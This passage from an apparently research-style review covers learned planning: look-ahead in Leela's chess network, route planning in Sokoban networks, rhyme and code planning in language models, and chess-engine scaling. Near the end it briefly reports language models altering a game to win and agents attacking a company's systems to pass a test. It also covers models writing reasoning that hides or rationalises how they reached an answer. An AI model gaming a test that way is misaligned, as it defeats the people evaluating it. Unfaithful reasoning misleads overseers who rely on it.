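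Planning in a learned model can still prevent a mistake in the real world. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a can in a basket. Its world model had learned from simulation and from ten attempts on the real robot, all of which failed. The model predicted that the can would hit the basket's rim, so the planner raised the release point, and the robot dropped the can inside.

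## Studies of look-ahead inside game-playing networks

MuZero runs a search that its programmers wrote, even though it learned the model it searches in. A network might also learn to look ahead within a single pass from input to output, without a search program. Researchers can't tell from strong play whether a network does this, so they have to examine its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its answer. They have found look-ahead in a chess network and in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. They have also found thousands of chess positions in which the look-ahead seems to work but the network still plays the wrong move.

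### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the tree search and studies the network's policy, which gives every legal move a probability. Without search, a bot using a slightly smaller version of the network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

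The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads in each layer. It stores a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, and the attention heads move information between squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about a future move on the squares that the move involves, so they looked there.

The researchers also needed positions that rules of thumb would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves more than a 10% chance. From the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network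 looks ahead to this third move, information stored on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

A technique called activation patching can test this.

1. The researchers make a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that spoils the winning move for a reason the small network mostly misses.
2. They run Leela's network on the changed position and record its activations.
3. They run it again on the original position, but at one square in one layer they insert the recorded activations.
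4. They measure how far the probability p of the correct move falls, using the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the 61 squares that were neither changed nor the landing square of the first or third move. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log-odds by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. So the network relies on something stored on the third move's square, although patching doesn't show what.

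### How the information travels

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set the weight connecting these two squares to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

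Other heads connect squares that are one move apart for a particular piece. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 that do this for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore appears to compute what the rook would attack from h4 before the rook is there.

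To find out what the third move's square stores, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. A probe can sometimes learn to solve the problem itself, so they trained a second probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. That probe reached only 15% accuracy, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned. A probe can't show that the network uses this information, but the patching and ablation results show that it does.

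These results are strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Such puzzles make up 83% of the selected set, compared with 47% before the selection. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were weaker, and ablating the single attention weight did less than ablating the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues also don't know why they found so little trace of the opponent's reply in the network.

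Looking ahead is also not enough for internal search, which requires a network to consider several lines of play, score them and choose between them. Jenner and colleagues followed only the correct line and did not test whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network considers more than one line, which is closer to search. It also reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, though how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

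### Solutions that disappear before the output

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined what Leela's network would play if it stopped early. They zeroed the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs moves. This method, known as the logit lens, gives a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

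In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating rose from 1082 at layer 10 to 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the complete network. The top-ranked move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice that forces checkmate. It ranks first at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A check that loses the queen ranks above it at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads at layer 12, but the knight sacrifice ends up with a probability of 88%.

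In other puzzles, the solution ranks first at some layer, then drops from first place and never regains it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network could follow the winning line after being given the correct first move, meaning that it gave each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50%.

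The criteria select for difficult positions, so forgetting is less common in ordinary puzzles. Results for a general set of 10,000 puzzles imply that about 450 were forgotten, or roughly two in five of those the network got wrong.

The errors follow a pattern. Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The correct first move is usually a check, a capture or both, but the network plays a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those take only two moves by the player.

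### Whether the look-ahead still works

The early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, so they could solve some of these puzzles without look-ahead, simply by favouring checks. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The results for forgotten puzzles resembled those for solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Ablating the single attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Look-ahead was also counted as present when patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test.

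Look-ahead can be present without being the reason an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Ablating the attention weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they ablated all the head's other weights. Ablating a similar weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. They describe the 29.9% and 44.4% figures as lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. The tests show that the solution depended on look-ahead for only a minority of the puzzles. In some of the others, the correct intermediate answer may come from a bias toward checks and sacrifices.

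Saying that the network has solved all of these puzzles internally also overstates the evidence. At the second-to-last layer, the correct move ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, often by a narrow margin. The network is much better at recognizing the win in these puzzles once the correct move has been played. Its value output gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after it.

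### The shift towards safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety was displacing the solutions. To measure such preferences, they used individual terms from the hand-written evaluation function of the 2016 Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. Their measure for a layer is

Σ π(m) · Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m and Δc(m) is the change in the score that the move causes. If a layer gives 60% to a move that makes the player's king safer by 20 points and 40% to one that makes it less safe by 10, its preference for king safety is 12 − 4 = 8.

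In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

This shift might accompany the forgetting without causing it, so the researchers tried to reverse it by steering. They calculated which change in the activations would most increase the weight the network gave to a given term, then added or subtracted that change while the network worked on a puzzle. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer worked best. In the general set, this raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4% on puzzles they had not used to choose the strength of the change. Random changes helped much less. The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside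 the general set.

With steering at its best setting on the general set, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The newly solved puzzles included 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so steering does more than recover lost solutions. It makes the network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because the first move is a check, capture or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten ones.

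Sandmann and colleagues checked whether this explained the whole effect. Terms that were better at picking out checks, captures and sacrifices tended to work better for steering, but the term for the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicted. Steering at layer 2 gave more direct support for their explanation. The recovered puzzles looked much the same as before through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. The early change therefore seems to have weakened the override rather than produced a better solution.

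This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution is still present after the last attention step and disappears in the calculation that follows, but Sandmann and colleagues can't say how that calculation implements the preference. They point out that Stockfish's hand-made terms are only proxies for whatever the network represents, and that they measured only the immediate effect of each move. They saw forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but ran their causal tests on only one network.

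### Whether training had asked for the wrong move

The network might have been doing just what its training rewarded. Leela's policy learns to match the share of visits each move receives in tree searches. If those searches also preferred the quiet moves, the fault would lie in the training objective.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the training search on every puzzle. In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of them. The second-to-last layer matched the resulting training targets better than the final output did in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The training objective would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. The last layer adds almost 600 Elo points in ordinary games, so a preference that helps there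 could survive training even if it does harm in rare positions.

The complete engine can correct the mistake, because its tree search tries the winning move and finds that it leads to a good position. But the policy gives that move a low probability, which delays the discovery. The table shows how often the engine chose the correct first move in forgotten puzzles when it used move probabilities from either the final or the second-to-last layer.

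| Positions searched | Final layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The engine had to examine 32 positions with the final layer to do slightly better than it did with the second-to-last layer and eight positions. The final layer was more useful in the other puzzles. When the engine examined one position using the second-to-last layer, it found the correct move in 76.7% of the puzzles that the complete network solved. With eight positions, it found the correct move in 98.6% of them.

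A network that runs without an outer search has nothing to correct such an override. Someone who inspected this network and found working look-ahead would expect it to play the winning move, and would be wrong on every forgotten puzzle. This is a problem for any audit that relies on finding search.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC learns to play the game well from rewards alone, although its programmers don't give it a search procedure or a world model. It stores a set of numbers for each square of the grid and updates them several times before every action.

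Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that such a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, from the 32 numbers one layer stores for a square, whether the agent will later push a box off that square and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own route. Both kinds did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had computed information about its future actions that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

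Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with flaws such as a missing step. Bush and colleagues tracked the routes from one update to the next and saw the network extend them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network switched from a short route that turned out to be blocked to a longer one, or reassigned a box to a different target.

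Such examples could be exceptions, so Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels. This gave the network 15 extra updates, during which the probes got steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do. The pause also helps the agent solve more levels. Early in training, this benefit grew as the probes became more accurate, which suggests that the network used the time to improve its plans.

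In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a separate network of the same type builds a route. Each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move off that square in one particular direction.

1. It activates squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
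2. At each update, learned weights extend a route by a square. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which stop the route. These can spread back along it and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative.
4. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the others.

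This is closer to internal search than anything researchers have shown in Leela's network, since it generates alternative routes and selects between them. It fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer less clearly. The targets mark where routes should end, but the strength of an activation on a few squares is not obviously a score for how well a complete plan solves the level.

### Changing the plans

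If the network acts on these plans, changing a plan should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a longer one. They altered the network's activations to represent the longer route, and counted a success if the agent solved the level by taking it. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
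|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Changing the agent's route nearly always worked. Changing a box's route failed in 44% of attempts at the first layer and 19% at the third, so the probes had found something that influences the agent but does not fully control it. The random changes also succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one direction to another. The success rate alone would therefore exaggerate how much the plan's content mattered.

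Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels directly. Changing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different next action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using probes. Changing the channels for the agent's own movements did so in only 53.2% of cases, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Taufeeque and colleagues also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that represent routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a reduction of 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The mechanism is only partly understood, as they couldn't identify what 21 of the 96 channels do.

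### Larger and unusual levels

Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming plans in levels unlike those it trained on. Some had additional boxes and targets, some had walls that appeared or disappeared during play, and some did not contain the agent. The examples show that the planning mechanism can operate in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't show how reliably the network solves such levels. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another type of network and in a network playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks learn to plan in environments generally.

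Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained only on 10 × 10 Sokoban boards and had learned to plan over the distances it met there. To get it to solve a 40 × 40 level, the researchers had to intervene by hand, multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 so that the network could maintain longer routes. The rules and goal of the game are the same on both boards, so the network needed a longer planning range rather than a better understanding of Sokoban.

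## Studies of planning in language models

A language model runs its network once for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. It could plan by looking ahead within a single run, as Leela's policy network does, by writing out possible continuations and comparing them, or by supplying moves and evaluations to a separate search program. Researchers can read a search that the model writes out, but they have to examine the network's activations to find planning within a single run.

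### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to rhyme and make sense. A model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end, or choose the rhyming word first and write towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

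The researchers expected the model to improvise. To examine it, they trained a second network that approximates parts of the model with 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The rabbit features also raised the probability of the word "like", since a comparison is a natural way to introduce a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

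In another experiment, researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, changing the features affected the ending only if the change was made at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the rhymes in the rest, or their tool may have missed its plans. The results show that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

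This is only partly like internal search. The model represents two candidate words and uses one of them, but the experiments don't show that it scores complete lines against an objective. The evidence for search is weaker here than in the Sokoban networks, which build whole routes and reject some of them.

### Telling planning from improvisation

A later word can be predictable from a model's activations even if the model isn't planning. For example, a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, but its output is easy to predict many tokens ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for planning.

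- Forward planning: the model has a representation of a later word or concept that causes it to write that word.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes it to write earlier words that lead up to the later one.

A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". That representation may cause it to write "Austin" later, but it probably doesn't cause the next word, "is", which the model would write whatever the capital was.

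Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a procedure.

1. Find the features that contribute to the model's next token.
2. Keep those that also promote a token that appears later in its answer.
3. Suppress them and let the model continue. It was planning if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears.

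If the features matter only immediately before the later token, the model is improvising. The procedure is inconclusive when the later token already appears in the prompt or when suppressing the features produces nonsense.

Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". This also rhymes, but none of the model's features met the conditions for planning. Features for the sounds of the rhyme and for the urge to grab something combined only at the last word.

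The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues tested it on 60 short Python tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. They classified its behavior on 24 of them, finding that it planned in 13 and improvised in 11. In one task, it had to sort a list of exam marks by the second item in each pair, which has index 1 in Python. Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

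### Planning in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen tested how planning changes with model size in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has planned the word "accountant" should write "an" first. The two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle two did better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

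Features for the planned word contributed to these choices. Suppressing them made models less likely to write a correct "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many failures, even in the middle-sized models. But representing the planned word was not enough to ensure correct grammar. In a similar task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

The Qwen models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the rest of the second line didn't lead up to it any better than the original line did. These models usually wrote most of the line with little planning, then detected that the end was near and retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. Occasionally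 they planned a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 models from four families, including Qwen-3, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme and took the difference between the two averages. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activations while the model read a new first line usually changed the rhyme of the line it wrote next. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

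To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. Every model found a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line contained some preparation for that rhyme.

The two results differ partly because the studies used different tests. Maar and colleagues counted any preparation that raised the rhyming rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two versions of the line, which could hide a small contribution from the earlier words. Small models may therefore prepare slightly for a rhyme without planning the whole line.

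Both groups found that models use different mechanisms for different tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried much of the rhyme information to later words, but the heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when a model plans its answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with common tasks where it most improves their predictions.

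They also point out that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and the model can then easily predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so it may learn to plan more. The results for Qwen-3 therefore don't limit how much planning larger models, or models trained in other ways, might do.

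### Stored rhymes that have no effect

A model can represent the coming rhyme at the line break without using that representation. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe trained on the line break's activations predicted the rhyme much better than one trained on the first token of the next line. The difference generally grew with model size.

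To test whether the models used this information, the researchers patched in activations from a first line that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the new word.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
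| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information at the line break. Five of its attention heads accounted for most of the transfer of the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The other models relied on the last word throughout. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, but Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of their models, including Gemma-3-27B.

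A model without a plan at the line break might still have one elsewhere. It could choose a rhyming word while processing the last word of the first line, and patching that position can't distinguish this choice from a record of that word's sound. But someone who used only the probe would have concluded that Llama-3.1-70B had a plan at the line break, even though the information there hardly affects what it writes.

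### Early commitment in small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) asked whether two small models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), can revise a rhyme after choosing it. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean a choice that a network makes in its early layers and that no later layer corrects.

In one poem, the third line ended in "about", and Gemma had to supply the last word of the fourth. Jacopin suppressed the model's features for that rhyme and added one for "around". Doing this at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about five in 100 million to 46%, but doing it at any other position had almost no effect. Once the model had chosen a word, adding a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25 didn't change the word, even at twice the original strength.

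A July 2026 correction narrows the claim. The first version treated the last token of the prompt as the equivalent of the line break in Claude's poems, but later experiments showed that changing the features at the line break has no effect in these two models. In the example, the last token comes right before the rhyming word. The experiment therefore shows how the network selects its next word. "Early" refers to layers of the network, not to an early point in the poem.

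Another of Jacopin's experiments is hard to reconcile with the claim that no layer reverses a choice. Gemma normally rhymed in two of ten couplets, but in eight when Jacopin skipped its last two layers. Those layers may override rhymes that earlier layers found, much as Leela's late layers override some winning sacrifices. Ten couplets are too few to measure the effect well.

In Llama, rhyming words appear in layers 11 to 14 (counting from zero) and disappear by the last layer. Jacopin suggests a network may need more than 16 layers to keep its choice until the output. This remains a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in training data and design.

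### Search written out or run by a program

Maar and colleagues mention a 2024 argument that a system which spends a constant amount of time on each token can't do principled reasoning by itself. Even if that is right about a single token, a model can do more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens and using what it has already written. They also cite studies from 2023 to 2025 that found language models poor at explicit planning, but those results don't show what newer models can do.

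Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, compared search run by a program with search that a model writes out. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model only on text about board games, including 3.1 billion chess positions. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write the position that follows a move, so it serves as the world model too.

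In the external search, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search and called the model to evaluate new positions. The model's chess rating rose steadily with the number of simulated continuations.

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 51 rating points. The ratings are approximate because they depend on Stockfish's results in fast games, and the language model with search is too slow to play at that speed.

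The model scored at least 99.5% on every measure of how accurately it predicted legal moves and the resulting positions, even on randomly generated boards. Errors can still build up over a long line of moves, because the search program discards badly formatted predictions but can't detect a well-formatted board with a piece on the wrong square.

For the written search, Schultz and colleagues converted minimax trees into text and trained the model to produce them. They call this "internal search", although the tree appears in the model's output. The prompt sets the depth and breadth, and the model writes out moves, resulting positions and evaluations before choosing a move. In tests, it searched up to two moves deep and four moves wide, and it played better with larger trees. In one example, it changed its preferred move after searching its three top-rated moves one step further.

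The experiment shows that a language model can learn to search systematically in text, but not that models do so when they reason about ordinary problems, since this model had trained on complete search trees with Stockfish evaluations and couldn't hold a conversation.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model decides

In the external search, the program records every position it considers and chooses its move from that record. A model's ordinary written reasoning may omit steps it used, and its answer may not depend on what it wrote. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

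Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also mislead. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased a model towards a wrong answer, and the model often wrote a chain of reasoning that justified it. They treat this as a form of planning because the model must have represented the answer before it wrote the steps that led to it.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that plans of this kind usually don't cover a whole chain of reasoning. The study probed models' activations while they reasoned in text and found that the activations mainly supported the next local steps, a planning horizon it describes as "myopic". The two findings are compatible if a model can aim at an answer suggested by the prompt but has to work towards an unknown answer step by step.

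### Scope and reliability

Most of the plans that researchers have found inside language models are for the next few words. In the carrot poem, the model plans to end a line with "rabbit". If someone deleted the finished poem, nothing in that plan would lead the model to write it again. The plans in the Python tasks are also for tokens, such as "1" or "sort", though the resulting program may do something useful when a person runs it. An agent that can type commands into a computer has a wider scope, because some of its text affects things outside the conversation.

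A model can plan a token and still get a short program wrong. Nainani and colleagues gave the 24 classified tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had not been instruction-tuned. It solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. The planned tasks may have been harder. But in some failures, the base model planned for the wrong token. When asked to form the largest number from a list of digits, it planned to write "max" and never sorted the digits. In another task, it planned for both a correct token and an incorrect one, and it produced the right formula when the researchers suppressed the incorrect plan.

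Maar and colleagues found that models that rhymed better also scored higher on the study's measures of planning. However, the rhyming word in Ma and Rui's couplets came only about eight tokens after the line break. None of the rhyme experiments tested whether a model can keep track of a goal over thousands of tokens and correct its mistakes along the way, as a long task requires.

The chess model shows that even a successful search can fail to win the game. Schultz and colleagues trained it to put each move's chance of winning into one of 64 ranges. By their formula, a lead worth 12 pawns is a 98.8% chance of winning. If the ranges are equally wide, the top one starts at 98.4%, so a move that keeps such a lead can get the same score as one that gives checkmate. The model could therefore reach a winning position and then move its pieces aimlessly. To solve this, the researchers also trained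 it to name Stockfish's preferred move, but the training data for written search didn't teach it to find the quickest win. In the tests of written search, they stopped each game once one side had a lead worth 12 pawns, so the ratings measure how well the model reaches winning positions, not whether it can finish the game.

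## Observations of engines and agents as their capability grows

Chess programs have improved for more than 40 years through faster computers, better search and better evaluation functions, but their searches still cover only chess. Many language models play chess badly, yet some have tried to win games by altering the game itself. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a company's systems to pass a test. These cases help show whether a bounded searcher starts to steer the world as it becomes more capable, or whether something else has to change first.

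### Forty years of stronger engines

Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the top program on a Swedish rating list in 1984 was rated 1631 and ran on a 4 MHz processor. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports regular gains on the same list up to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and came when the testers introduced faster computers and a strong new program, Rybka 3, at about the same time.

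AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year the highest program rating passed the highest human rating. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, notes that the human rating record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, has stood since May 2014, while programs have kept improving.

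More computing power accounts for part of the gain. "A closer look at chess scalings" matched Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, against a copy with half as much thinking time, and kept halving the time.

| Positions searched per move | Estimated rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 |

Each row has 16 times as many positions as the one above. The first increase adds 899 points, the next 403 and the last 97. The figures are rough. In a similar experiment with another engine, Houdini 3, the gains fell off later.

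Better software also matters. By the same post's estimate, Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, about ten years before the programs of the day running on home computers reached that level.

Some of the improvement in software came from evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the addition of a neural network that estimates the value of a position, as an alternative to the hand-written formula. The engine still used alpha-beta search. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version with the formula, a gain of about 93 Elo points. According to the Stockfish wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the formula was about 250 points weaker than the network, and the developers removed it in August 2023.

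Stockfish has continued to improve. Its developers put version 14 at least 400 points above version 7, a top engine of 2016. Version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. That rating isn't directly comparable to Carlsen's 2882, because it comes from games between engines. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, another rating site, calls its numbers "Computer Elo" for this reason.

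### What the improvements left alone

Stockfish's 2020 neural network takes a chess position and returns a number, as the hand-written formula did. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threats between pieces, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers trained the latest networks on hundreds of billions of positions, all from chess. Version 19 is also stricter about its input and quits with an error if it receives an invalid position or command.

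Stockfish can now play more kinds of chess, such as Fischer Random, but only because programmers added the rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) calls the domain of chess engines a "reduced, abstracted world", different from the sport that people play. Stockfish has become far better at finding moves in that world, but it has gained no way to affect anything outside it.

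Stockfish is good evidence that a system can grow stronger without growing in scope. It is weaker evidence about neural networks that learn their whole behaviour, because Stockfish's programmers fixed its candidates and inputs in code, where no improvement to its search or evaluation function could have changed them. Training might widen a network's scope while making it more capable.

### What would have to change

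Suppose Stockfish's developers wanted it to keep winning when things went wrong in the room. They could change four parts of the program.

- Candidate actions: the program could ask its assistant to check the pieces, as well as choosing moves.
- World model: it would need to predict what such a request achieves. Otherwise the search couldn't tell a useful request from a pointless one.
- Objective: it could aim for the result that the tournament officials record, instead of a win in the stored position.
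- Feedback: a camera could show it the real board before every move, so that each new plan started from there.

The camera alone would be enough to handle a bishop that someone has knocked onto another square. The program would detect where the bishop was and search from that position, without any new actions.

A chess program might not need a different objective to act outside the board. Suppose it could make a loud noise, and its model predicted that the noise would make its grandmaster opponent blunder. A search for checkmate would then sometimes choose the noise. This can happen even if the objective refers only to the board, as long as the search considers actions outside the board and the model predicts their effects on the game.

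### Language models told to win

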